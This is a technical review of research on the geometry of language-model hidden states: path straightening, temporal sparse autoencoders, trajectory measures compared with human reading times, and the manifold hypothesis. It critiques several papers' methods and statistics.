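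| Capitals: template | Rises steadily | F = 152.7 |
| Capitals: answer | No reliable change | F = 0.67, p = 0.72 |
| Riddles: question | No reliable change | t = 1.24, p = 0.21 |
| Riddles: options | Rises | t = 12.46, d = 1.8 |
| Riddles: answer | Falls | t = 6.38, d = 1.0 |

Other few-shot tasks, such as counting the colour words in a list of animals, showed a broadly similar pattern. In a task that asked for the last of five items, straightening in both the template and the answer first changed in the opposite direction and then recovered.

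These results count against the idea that straightening is how models predict in general, since the model can answer correctly without a straighter path through the answer. Text length alone probably doesn't explain the straightening either, because the same additional context straightens one part of an example and not another.

But the answer is an awkward place to look for straightening. A word such as "Riga" may be only one or two tokens long, so its turning angle can depend partly on the template around it. More importantly, the model predicts the first token of the answer from the state at the colon, which belongs to the template. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), a source of these few-shot tasks, shows that the model can carry out the task in a prompt without examples when the colon's state is transferred into it. If a straighter path helps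 to predict the answer, the path should straighten just before the answer, and that is where straightening rises.

This objection is weaker for the riddles. Their answer part includes the words before the chosen letter, as in "Answer: (E)", and the path through this part became more crooked.

### A set of tools or predictable formatting

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a model uses different strategies for different tasks. On their account, it straightens the path when it continues a sequence but uses some other mechanism to match questions with answers. This is possible, but a lack of straightening is not evidence of any particular alternative mechanism. A single mechanism could also produce different angles when it processes different kinds of text.

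A simpler explanation is that repeated formatting is predictable. After a few examples, the model can predict with near certainty that "A:" will follow the question, and earlier experiments on GPT-2 XL had already linked predictable text to straighter paths. Predictability would explain the result for the template without a separate strategy. It would also explain the results for the riddle options, whose letters and brackets repeat even though their words change, and for the questions, where a new country is hard to guess however many examples come before it.

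Examples should make a correct answer easier to predict, yet its path doesn't straighten, and the path through the repeated formatting "Answer: (" apparently bends more. So predictability alone probably doesn't determine the angle. It must also depend on what neighbouring states have in common, and an answer often brings in a word unlike those just before it. This explanation seems a better starting point than a toolkit, because it can be tested by comparing template and answer tokens that have the same surprisal. If the answers' paths are still more crooked, the difference must come from something other than predictability.

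Hosseini and colleagues studied only Gemma 2. They made no causal intervention, so their results can't show whether straightening helps the model in any of these tasks. King and colleagues changed the angle directly in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, but they used ordinary stories. Changing the angle at the colon of a few-shot prompt would show whether the straighter path there affects the answer or only reflects the repeated template.

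## Splitting each state into what the context predicts and what is new

Neighbouring hidden states share some information, such as the topic of the text, and differ in other information, such as the current word. A simple model of this treats each state as a sum:

$$h_t = p_t + n_t$$

Here $p_t$ changes slowly and depends mostly on the context, while $n_t$ changes quickly and comes with the current token. Such a path can be jagged from one token to the next and still drift smoothly over a whole passage.

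Suppose each part has half of the variance, the slow part keeps 98 percent of its deviation from the average at each token, and the fast part is independent from token to token. The formula that links autocorrelation to angle then gives a turn of about 119 degrees, almost as sharp as in a path through random points. But averaging every 20 successive states reduces the fast part's share of the variance from 50 to about 5 percent, leaving mostly the slow drift.

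### What changes along a text

Lubana, Rager and colleagues, in *Priors in Time*, looked for slow structure in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They began with how varied the states at one position are across many texts. If $x$ and $x'$ are the states of two different texts at position $t$, scaled to length 1, their measure is

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\mathbb E[(x\cdot x')^2]}$$

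The paper's "intrinsic dimension" is the participation ratio, computed without subtracting the average state. It rises steadily with position in both models. When Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text, it stayed flat, which was guaranteed because shuffling gives every position the same mixture of states.

They interpret the rise as a growing number of concepts in each state. A simpler explanation is that longer prefixes differ more from one another. The first position can have at most one distinct state per vocabulary entry, whereas by position 500 almost every text has a unique prefix. This would also explain why Lubana and colleagues found lower values in Gemma for simple stories (about 65 to 80) than for web text (about 90 to 120), since simple stories resemble one another more. Because the measure compares different texts at one position, it doesn't show that the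 path of any single text occupies more dimensions as the text goes on.

The number also needs caution because another plot in the same paper shows Gemma's values for web text below 10. A shared average direction could cause a gap of this size. If it gave every pair of states a cosine of 0.4, the measure could not exceed 1/0.16, or about 6, however many other directions the states used.

Lubana and colleagues measured autocorrelation as the cosine between each state and the states 5 to 20 tokens before it. The results depend on position in the text, so the sequence is not stationary, and the turning-angle formula can hold only approximately, over short stretches. The measurements also omit lags 1 and 2, which the formula requires.

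### What 80 percent of the variance means

Lubana and colleagues projected each state $h_t$ onto the preceding $w$ states to find the weighted sum of those states closest to $h_t$. With a context of 500 tokens, these sums account for up to 80 percent of the variance of $h_t$.

The method chooses the 500 weights after seeing $h_t$, so it is not forecasting $h_t$. Even random directions would account for some of the variance. In a space of $d$ dimensions, $w$ random directions account for about $w/d$ of it, which for 500 tokens is 22 percent in Gemma 2 2B (2,304 dimensions) and 12 percent in Llama 3.1 8B (4,096 dimensions). The paper also plots a random-direction baseline, and real contexts account for much more of the variance. The difference is clearer for short contexts. The curves Lubana and colleagues fitted to their measurements give about 45 percent at position 40, where random directions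 would account for less than 2 percent.

But random directions are too easy a baseline, because hidden states don't spread evenly over the whole space. If they varied evenly in only 100 directions, 40 states from an unrelated text would account for 40 percent of the variance. A fairer comparison would project each state onto the states of a different text, which would show how much of the 80 percent is due to this context.

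### Sparse autoencoders and independence over time

Lubana and colleagues made these measurements to challenge a popular tool. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h_t \approx D z_t$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction, and there are usually several times as many columns as the state has dimensions. The code $z_t$ gives the amount of each direction, and nearly all its entries are zero. Researchers call these directions "features" and label each one by looking at the texts in which it is most active. One feature might be active for slang, for example, and another for universities.

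An autoencoder learns its dictionary by minimising a sum over positions:

$$\sum_t \left(\lVert h_t - D z_t\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t)\right)$$

The penalty $R$ grows with the number or size of the non-zero entries. Minimising this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under a prior belief about what codes look like. Since the penalty adds up over positions, the prior multiplies:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_t e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

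Under a product prior of this form, the codes at different positions are independent and have the same distribution. A text that was about universities at the previous token is then no more likely than any other to be about universities at the current one. The prior also implies that a state late in a text needs about as many features as an early one.

This is a mismatch with language, but a prior only favours some codes over others and doesn't rule any out. The autoencoder computes $z_t$ from $h_t$, so similar neighbouring states can still have similar codes. A common variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features, so it can use more of them later in a text.

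Lubana and colleagues also prove that the autoencoder can assign different features to nearby states. Suppose the states fill a smooth surface of $m$ dimensions and the autoencoder can use only $K$ features at a time, with $K$ smaller than $m$. Any fixed set of $K$ features can reproduce at most a $K$-dimensional slice of the surface, so the autoencoder has to switch to other features somewhere to reproduce the rest accurately. On a flat two-dimensional patch with $K = 1$, for example, each feature covers a single line, and two points close together may get different features. An analyst who looked only at the codes could then miss that the points were neighbours.

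The proposition guarantees a switch somewhere in a large enough region, which is weaker than the claim that neighbouring points generally get unrelated codes. Its condition is also hard to check, because $m$ is the local dimension of the surface. The measure that rises along the text is a different quantity, so we can't use it to determine whether $K$ is too small.

### How Temporal Feature Analysis works

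As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each state in three steps:

1. A linear map, followed by setting negative entries to zero, turns the current state and all earlier ones into codes.
2. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of the earlier ones. This average, translated back through the dictionary, is the predictable part $p_t$.
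3. The method subtracts $p_t$ from $h_t$ and gives the remainder to an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which describes it with a few features. This is the novel part $n_t$.

Training adjusts all the steps together so that the two parts add up to $h_t$ as closely as possible. Calling one part "predictable" is an overstatement, because the second step uses $h_t$ itself to decide which earlier states to average. The paper describes the two parts as orthogonal. The formula doesn't guarantee this, but they were nearly orthogonal in practice, with an average similarity of −0.02.

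After training on a billion states from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed web text as well as the best ordinary autoencoder, explaining 79 percent of the variance. The two parts contribute in very different ways:

| Text | Predictable part: share of length | Predictable part: variance explained | Novel part: share of length | Novel part: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
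| Stories | 76% | 11% | 24% | 64% |
| Web text | 81% | 17% | 20% | 66% |
| Code | 74% | 14% | 26% | 65% |

The predictable part's 80 percent is a share of length and the projection's 80 percent is a share of variance, so the agreement Lubana and colleagues report between them means little. The predictable part is long but explains little variance, so it probably consists largely of an average that all states share. By variance, most of what this method recovers from a state is new at each token.

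The split also depends on depth. In a layer about four-fifths of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, the novel part came to dominate during training. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context that no longer helps predict the next token, and that ordinary autoencoders may suit those layers better. This fits Kim's finding that information about the previous token largely disappears in the last layers.

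### Stories, dialogue and garden-path sentences

Lubana and colleagues drew the paths in two or three dimensions with UMAP, a method that keeps neighbouring points together but distorts distances and angles. They then calculated each drawn path's tortuosity, which is higher for more winding paths. In a short children's story, it was 76.9 for the original states, 98.2 for the novel part and only 2.8 for the predictable part. In a conversation between a user and an assistant, the values were 24.8, 30.0 and 2.0. Across 1,000 conversations, the predictable part also separated the user's words from the assistant's, although the method was trained only on a version of the model without chat training. The tortuosity values describe the drawings, so we can't convert them into turning angles in the original space.

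The results on story events come from measured cosine similarities rather than a drawing. GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with abrupt scene changes and marked where each event began. In one, two girls look at the stars and then start writing Python code. For the predictable part, the average similarity between two tokens was 0.56 within the same event and −0.04 across different events. The figures were 0.13 and −0.01 for the novel part, and 0.12 and 0.01 for a BatchTopK autoencoder. This is good evidence that the predictable part follows events when the boundaries are this obvious. Ordinary stories, where one scene leads gradually to the next, would be a harder test.

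The experiment on garden-path sentences is less convincing. In "The old man the boat", readers tend to take "man" as a noun until "the boat" shows it is a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous ones, like "The sailors man the boat". They measured how similar each verb's code was to those of its subject and object. In the predictable part, the similarities were 0.47 and 0.85 for one set of sentences and 0.44 and 0.79 for the other. For BatchTopK, the similarity to the subject was 0.05 in one set and 0.44 in the other. They conclude that only the predictable part represents the correct reading consistently.

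But a code that didn't represent the ambiguity at all would also give similar results for both sets. Also, later words never change an earlier state, so the state at "man" can't contain the solution. At most it can keep both readings open, as the paper suggests when explaining the similarity test.

Lubana and colleagues ran one causal test, using the random walks over a grid of words that Park and colleagues introduced. They replaced part of the last state with the predictable code of another word on a 3 by 3 grid. The model's predictions moved to that word's neighbours for four of the nine words. The same replacement with ordinary autoencoder codes essentially never worked.

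### Methods that look for slow features

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) divides a sparse autoencoder's features into a high-level and a low-level group. An extra training term rewards high-level codes that are similar at neighbouring tokens and different across texts. The low-level features can capture whatever remains. Because training rewards smooth high-level codes, finding them is weak evidence about the language model.

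The division may not work as intended either. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that the two groups did not clearly differ in how long their signals lasted. In a small Pythia model, the high-level features were less smooth than the low-level ones.

Luo and colleagues object to deciding in advance which features should be slow. Their own method gives every feature $j$ a running value $s_{j,t}$, which mixes its previous value with its new activation $a_{j,t}$:

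$$s_{j,t} = \lambda_j s_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t}$$

The method learns each $\lambda_j$ by training to reconstruct the states. A feature loses half its value in about 7 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.9$, and in about 69 when $\lambda_j = 0.99$. Most features were fast, and a small minority were slow. On a text made of exam questions from different subjects, the slowest ones indicated the current subject nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels. The method adds about 16,000 parameters, compared with roughly a billion for the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis, and Luo and colleagues report that it also reconstructs the states more accurately.

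Another criticism is that these methods still work token by token. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that a temporal autoencoder may link neighbouring codes, but it is still trained mainly to reproduce single-token states. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) instead trains on the average state of a whole span. This may work better for finding what a long passage is about, but averaging removes the path the states take within it.

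### Smoothness in the states and smoothness from averaging

Any method that averages over earlier tokens will produce a smooth path, even from states with no slow structure. Suppose the hidden states were independent and we replaced each one with the average of the latest 20. The mean squared step would shrink to one twentieth of the mean squared distance between random pairs of averages, and the turning angle would fall from 120 to 90 degrees. The predictable part in Temporal Feature Analysis is a weighted average of earlier codes, so some of its smoothness must come from the method.

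The predictable codes form distinct blocks that match the events, whereas a fixed average of 20 tokens would blur every event boundary. To produce these blocks, the attention layer must be using information about events that is already in the states. The paths are very smooth only when the novel part is available to absorb the fast changes. When Lubana and colleagues trained a version with only the predictable part, it explained just 40 percent of the variance of web text and its paths were much more winding.

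Measurements that need no trained splitting method give better evidence about the states themselves. Lubana and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which separates slow from fast changes, to the states of each story. The lowest tenth of the frequencies held about half of the signal, compared with about a tenth if the states were independent. However, their description doesn't mention subtracting the average state first. If they didn't, the average could account for much of that half, because a constant offset has zero frequency.

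Luo and colleagues provide a stronger test, because their control has a similar offset. They trained ordinary autoencoders, which don't favor slow features, then compared natural documents with sequences of sentences taken from different documents. After a feature became active, its signal in the hidden states faded more slowly in the natural documents. Earlier feature activations also helped reconstruct a later state, but only if they came from the same document. The hidden states therefore contain some slow information whether or not a method is designed to find it, and this information depends on the wider context as well as the current sentence.

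Its share of the total is less certain, but the predictable part explains little of the variance and there are few slow features, which both suggest a minority. The same control could also show how much smoothness Temporal Feature Analysis adds. If the predictable path were almost as smooth for sentences from unrelated documents as for a real story, most of its smoothness would come from the averaging.

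## Where the path turns, and whether human readers slow down there

Most of the hidden state is new at each token, so the path from token to token turns constantly. Readers tend to slow down at unexpected words, and a language model's surprisal predicts part of this slowdown. If hidden states resemble a reader's developing understanding of a text, readers might also slow down at some of the path's turns, even when the word there isn't surprising.

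### Garden-path sentences and self-paced reading

A garden-path sentence leads readers to a wrong interpretation, which a later word rules out. In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", most readers first take "fed" as the main verb, so that the girl is feeding the lamb. That reading no longer works at "remained", and they have to switch to one in which someone fed the lamb to the girl. The control sentence, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm", doesn't mislead them.

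In a self-paced reading experiment, participants press a key to reveal each word, and dashes replace the words they have already read. The time between key presses is the reading time. A difficult word often slows people down on the next words too, so researchers usually analyse the disambiguating word ("remained") together with the two after it. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) report that readers spend over 300 milliseconds longer on these three words than in the control sentences. GPT-2's surprisal on these words is also about 4 bits higher than in the controls, but reading time usually rises by only about 2 milliseconds per bit, so surprisal predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds.

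Researchers disagree about how to explain the rest. Timkey and colleagues limited how many grammatical analyses a model could consider at once, which increased the predicted slowdown but not nearly enough. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, measured how much each new word changes a parser's probabilities for the possible sentence structures. That measure fitted the reading times better than surprisal did. But surprisal may still be able to explain the slowdown. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on human reading times for garden-path sentences, and its surprisal then captured the slowdown on sentences it hadn't seen.

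### Extrapolating from the last three words

In *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, Elan Barenholtz proposes that direction also matters. On this account, the early words of a garden-path sentence build momentum towards the wrong interpretation, and the disambiguating word reverses it. Barenholtz tests this with the line-fitting method mentioned earlier. The trajectory extrapolation error is the distance between the line's continuation and the actual state. A long step can also make this error large, so it doesn't measure only turning.

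Barenholtz used two sets of reading times. The first has data from more than 2,000 readers on 24 garden-path items, each with an ambiguous and an unambiguous version. The second, Natural Stories, has data from 181 readers on ten stories totaling about 10,000 words. Its developers edited the stories to include many rare constructions while keeping them fluent, according to *The Natural Stories Corpus* (2017), so the stories are not quite ordinary prose.

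In Natural Stories, where the error is almost unrelated to surprisal (a correlation of 0.044), Barenholtz split the words into thirds on each measure and compared average log reading times, with words low on both as the baseline. Words with high surprisal and low error were 0.039 above the baseline, or about 4 percent slower. Words with low surprisal and high error were 0.008 above it, or about 0.8 percent slower. For a word that normally takes 350 milliseconds, these are delays of about 14 and 3 milliseconds. Words high on both were 0.047 above the baseline, the sum of the two effects.

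The main regressions control for word length, position, frequency and the reading time of the previous word. The table shows how much the fit improved when Barenholtz added the extrapolation error to a regression that already included surprisal. The measure of fit is the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra predictors. An improvement of 2 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

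| Model | Reading data | Improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Garden-path sentences | 10.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Garden-path sentences | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | Garden-path sentences | 13.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | Natural Stories | 2.5 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | Natural Stories, 100 readers | 67.0 |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | Natural Stories, 100 readers | 13.3 |

The effect appears in two model families that encode position differently, which is the best evidence that it isn't a quirk of GPT-2. The garden-path results are weaker than you would expect from the number of readers, because the error varies mainly between sentences and there are only 24 items. The garden-path effect shrank when Barenholtz let average reading time differ by item.

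The fit also depends on the window size in a way that is hard to explain. In layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, a line through three words improved the garden-path fit by 10.7, a line through five words didn't improve it, and a line through seven words improved it by 31.4. These figures don't support Barenholtz's suggestion that the three-word window may match how far ahead people plan when they speak, since the seven-word window did better and the five-word window didn't help.

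A further control tested whether the error merely reflects the length of the latest step. When the GPT-2 regression included both measures, longer steps went with faster reading and larger errors with slower reading. Barenholtz concludes that large movements help reading when they continue the path and that departures from it slow reading down. In Pythia, however, both measures predicted reading speed in the same direction. The reported correlation between the two measures in GPT-2 is also puzzlingly low, at 0.16. Both depend heavily on the last two states, so they should correlate at about 0.8 for independent Gaussian points and about 0.6 for a random walk. Until someone explains the low correlation, this control is weak evidence.

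### Noise gives the same figures as momentum

To check whether the path has a persistent direction, Barenholtz measured the cosine between the fitted line and the step to the current word, then did the same for each of the next three steps. In layer 6, the average absolute cosine was 0.44 at the current word and 0.10 one word later. Random vectors in 768 dimensions would give about 0.029, so 0.44 looks like strong evidence of continuity.

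But 0.029 is the wrong baseline, because the fitted line and the step both depend on $h_{t-1}$. The line through three states runs parallel to $h_{t-1}-h_{t-3}$, and the step to the current word is $h_t-h_{t-1}$. The state $h_{t-1}$ appears in these two differences with opposite signs, as the middle point does in two successive steps, so for independent states the cosine is again about $-1/2$.

One word later, the step is $h_{t+1}-h_t$, which shares no point with the line, so the average cosine is zero. Pure noise would therefore give an absolute cosine of about 0.50 that falls almost to zero after one word. For a line through five words, the same calculation gives 0.45, and Barenholtz measured 0.39. Going from three words to five lowers the figure by about 11 percent both in the noise calculation and in GPT-2.

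The measured values are slightly lower than those for independent points, which a little carried-over context can explain. Suppose that each state keeps a fifth of the previous state's deviation from the average and the rest is new and random:

| Absolute cosine, three-word line | Current word | One word later | Two words later | Three words later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
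| Independent points, before random scatter | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One fifth carried over, before random scatter | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 12 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Random scatter alone makes the calculated values greater than zero, because absolute values can't cancel out. This minimum is 0.029 only if the steps vary equally in all 768 dimensions. If their participation ratio were about 100, it would be 0.08, which is where the layer 6 figures level off. A path that keeps a fifth of each deviation from one token to the next has a mean turning angle of about 114 degrees, so it has no momentum in any useful sense.

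Barenholtz reports only the absolute value of the cosine, which leaves out the most important fact, its sign. The cosine would be positive if the path had momentum and negative if it were noisy. It is probably negative, given the wide turning angles in other GPT-2 models. Surprising words had slightly lower absolute cosines (a correlation of −0.10), which Barenholtz interprets as disruption of the path. But if the cosines are negative, a lower absolute value means that the path doubles back less at surprising words.

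The last layer needs a different explanation, because its cosine stays at 0.54 for three words. In GPT-2's last layer, a few unusually large dimensions dominate any comparison between states. Timkey and van Schijndel (*All Bark and No Bite*, 2021) removed three of the 768 dimensions and found that the similarities between the remaining vectors explained only 23 percent of the variation in the original similarities. Subtracting the average state didn't stop these dimensions from dominating, because they also vary a great deal. Removing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

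Two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.50 in three. So a constant 0.54 is about what we would expect if two or three dimensions dominated the steps, even if the path had no persistent direction. Rescaling every dimension to equal variance, as Timkey and van Schijndel recommend, would show whether the steps align more than random directions would.

Barenholtz acknowledges that direction in layer 6 disappears after one word, and claims only short-range continuity. But the shared point accounts for the short-range figure too. The statistical link with reading times still holds, because it doesn't depend on the random baseline. The extrapolation error contains some information about reading that GPT-2's surprisal lacks, though that information may have nothing to do with momentum.

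### The error depends most on the previous word

The formula for the fitted line suggests one other source for this information. Continuing a line through three states by one step gives

$$\hat h_t = \frac{4h_{t-1}+h_{t-2}-2h_{t-3}}{3}$$

For independent points with equal variance, the previous state $h_{t-1}$ contributes 53 percent of the squared error and the current state 30 percent. A large error may therefore mean that the previous word was unusual, and readers may still be slow because of that word. Including the previous word's reading time in the regression removes some of this spillover. Yoshida and colleagues control for it more directly with the surprisal of the two preceding words, which would be worth adding here.

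The garden-path sentences have the same problem. Barenholtz found larger errors at the disambiguating word in ambiguous sentences than in their controls, as the momentum account predicts. But Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff (2022), in *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2*, had found that the two versions already differ before that word. Their example starts with "The captive walked into the dark cave lit by torches tried to escape", which they compared with a version that makes clear someone walked the captive into the cave. After subtracting the average state, GPT-2's states in the two versions were nearly perpendicular just before "tried". So the larger extrapolation error could come from the path's position before the disambiguating word rather than from a reversal at that word.

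Jurayj and colleagues also found a difference at "cave", just before "lit". The sentence could have continued "lit the torches", which would have been another garden path, but "by" ruled this out. Surprisal didn't reflect that possibility, so the hidden states contained information that the probability of the next word missed, though this was unrelated to a turn in the path.

Some of the ambiguous sentences also differ from their controls in the words inside the three-word window. In "The girl found the lamb remained calm", the window before "remained" contains "found the lamb", but in the control, which adds "that" after "found", it contains "that the lamb". Part of the difference in error could come from having "that" in the window instead of "found".

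Storer and Zimmerman (2026) report a reversal in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, but in a different kind of path. They use RoBERTa, a model without a causal mask, and recompute one token's vector every time they add a word. The path shows how later context changes the representation of that token. It makes what they call a "U-turn" in garden-path sentences, and a classifier trained on such paths recognised these sentences with about 98.5 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 56 percent when they shuffled the steps. In GPT-2 this path would be a single point, because later words never change an earlier state.

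### Readers slow down where the path is straightest

Sentence endings are a different test, because readers reliably slow down there. Psychologists call this the wrap-up effect and often attribute it to the work of putting the sentence's meaning together. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, Rui He, Philipp Homan and Wolfram Hinzen compared people's reading times for Natural Stories with the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on the same stories.

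| Measure | What it compares | Around the end of a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Human reading time | Words | Peaks at the last word |
| Turning of the path | Successive words, last layer | Rises just before the last word, then falls to its minimum there |
| Size of the update | Successive words | Peaks at the first word of the next sentence |
| Surprisal | Each word with its context | Peaks at the first word of the next sentence |
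| Local intrinsic dimension | Each word with its 100 nearest neighbours, last layer | Peaks at the last word |
| Layer curvature and length-to-chord ratio | One word across successive layers | Both fall at the last word |

Only the turning and the update size describe steps along the path from word to word. The local dimension describes the cloud of states around a word, regardless of reading order. It is only loosely local, since 100 neighbours are a tenth of a story's roughly 1,000 words. The last row describes paths across layers, so its fall is not further evidence that the path from word to word straightens.

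Readers are slowest at the last word of a sentence, where the path turns least, the opposite of what we'd expect if sharp turns slowed them down. They speed up again at the next word, even though the model's state changes most and surprisal is highest there. The turn at the last word also depends on the step to the next sentence, which readers haven't seen yet, so they can't be responding to that turn.

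The straightening may partly come from how He, Homan and Hinzen handled punctuation. They averaged the states of all the tokens in a word, and counted the full stop as part of a sentence's last word. Suppose all the token states were independent, each ordinary word had one token, and the last word had two. The average of two states would usually lie closer to the overall mean than a single state would. The mean turn at the last word would then be about 109 degrees instead of 120, and the turns at the words on either side would be about 125. The turns would therefore rise, fall and recover, as in Qwen, even if the model didn't treat the end of a sentence differently. Full stops could have the opposite effect if their states lie far from all the others, so checking this explanation would require repeating the measurement without the punctuation.

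Punctuation could also affect the extrapolation error. Barenholtz used the state at the last token of each word, which at the end of a sentence is probably the full stop. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant dimensions respond strongly to full stops, so the path may jump there. Readers also slow down there, for other reasons, and the regression doesn't control for sentence endings. Yoshida and colleagues leave out sentence-final words because of the wrap-up effect. Doing the same here might remove some or all of the link between extrapolation error and reading time.

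### What a sharp turn marks

A sharp turn is at best weak evidence of surprise. Surprisal is almost unrelated to the extrapolation error and, in GPT-2 XL, only weakly correlated with the turning angle. In Qwen, the path turns least at the last word of a sentence.

The words themselves suggest that the explanation is a change of word class. Many of those with low surprisal and high error are connectives such as "and" and "that". Barenholtz found that words with high surprisal and low error included rarer nouns that fit the story, such as "ocean" and "manor", but also "then" and "however", which are harder to explain this way.

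A simple model shows how word class could bend the path. Suppose there are two classes of word, each with its own average state, and that class accounts for half of the variance while the rest is independent for each word. The turn at a word then depends on its neighbours:

- If the word differs in class from both neighbours, the path turns by about 146 degrees.
- If all three words belong to the same class, it turns by 120 degrees.
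- If the word differs from only one neighbour, it turns by about 107 degrees.

The sharpest turns would come at a word such as "and" in "dogs and cats", because the path goes to a different region and comes straight back. When the classes are equally common and occur in random order, the mean angle is still 120 degrees, so it would not reveal this pattern.

Word class seems the best of the three explanations, but it is a guess based on a few example words. A word such as "that" also changes which sentence structures are possible, so the turn could instead reflect the syntactic update that Zhou and colleagues measure. A regression of the turning angle on both word class and syntactic update could separate the two. Adding the angle to a regression of reading times on those same two variables would show whether readers respond to the turn itself.

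## Whether the states lie on a manifold

A manifold is a set of points that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension near each point. The surface of a ball, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. Many papers assume that hidden states lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Even if this is true, the path of a text need not be smooth, because it can jump from one part of a smooth manifold to another.

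### What the hypothesis claims

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) states the manifold hypothesis separately for each layer. The hypothesis is that some smooth, connected manifold contains every hidden state the layer can produce, and that the manifold's dimension $k$ is much smaller than the number of coordinates $d$.

Taken literally, the claim that hidden states lie on a manifold is true of almost any model, because a smooth curve, which is a one-dimensional manifold, can pass through all of the model's finitely many states. The claim is informative only if it also limits how sharply the manifold can bend. One such limit is the reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, because its centre is equally far from all of its points. A curve through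 a million unrelated states would have a tiny reach.

Researchers have looked for manifolds in four different sets of points, and a result for one set doesn't carry over to the others:

- the embedding table, which holds one fixed vector for each vocabulary entry
- the states of many texts at one layer
- the states of one text at one layer, which make up an across-token trajectory
- the states as one quantity varies, such as the year a text mentions, usually averaged over everything else

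### Dimension from nearest neighbours

On a $k$-dimensional manifold, the number of points within a small distance $r$ of a given point grows in proportion to $r^k$. Doubling the distance doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. The TWO-NN estimator, which Mabrok uses, needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second nearest, $r_2$. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within that distance, so the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds a number $x$ with probability $x^{-k}$. The logarithm of the ratio then averages $1/k$, which gives the estimate

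$$\hat k = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^n \ln(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}$$

for $n$ points. On a surface, the second neighbour is typically about 65 percent further away than the first. In 20 dimensions it is only about 5 percent further.

The participation ratio measures roughly how many directions the states' variance is spread across, which can be more than their intrinsic dimension. For example, a curve whose variance is split equally among six principal components has a participation ratio of 6 but an intrinsic dimension of 1.

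The estimator assumes that neighbours are close enough for the manifold to look flat, but they rarely are in many dimensions. Among 1,800 points spread evenly through a 20-dimensional ball, the point nearest the centre is typically about two thirds of the way to the edge. Halving that distance would take about a million times as many points. The estimator also produces a number for any set of points, so it can't show that they lie on a manifold.

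### The embedding table

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) test whether token embeddings lie on a manifold. For each token, they count the other tokens within distance $r$ and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of $r$. The slope of this plot is the dimension. On a manifold, the slope should stay constant for distances below the reach, so they reject the hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly.

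They also test a looser structure called a fibre bundle, which can have extra dimensions at small scales. For example, a long, narrow strip looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. The slope for a fibre bundle may therefore fall with distance but should never rise.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fibre bundle | Chance rejections per test at the 0.001 level |
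|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 |

The last column shows how many rejections we would expect by chance if every token satisfied the hypothesis and the p-values were not corrected for the number of tokens tested. Robinson and colleagues say that their p-values account for multiple testing, but the number of manifold rejections is close to this chance level. The most extreme individual results are better evidence. In GPT-2, the smallest p-value is about 0.00000003, whereas we would expect about 0.00002 by chance. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that even a genuine rejection could mean either that the tokens do not lie on a manifold or that they lie on one that bends more sharply than the test assumes.

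Their other argument is that the dimension varies too much from token to token. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but at small distances the middle half of GPT-2's tokens have estimated dimensions between 20 and 531. Estimates in the hundreds are unreliable with only 50,257 points, though noise is unlikely to explain the whole range. The token embeddings probably don't lie on a gently curved manifold.

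This doesn't settle whether hidden states lie on a manifold, because the layers can change the shape. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some irregularities come from tokens with several meanings, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb. If two strands of meaning cross at one token, as in a figure eight, the shape isn't a manifold at the crossing. But if context then moves one strand above the other, the figure becomes an ordinary loop, which is a manifold.

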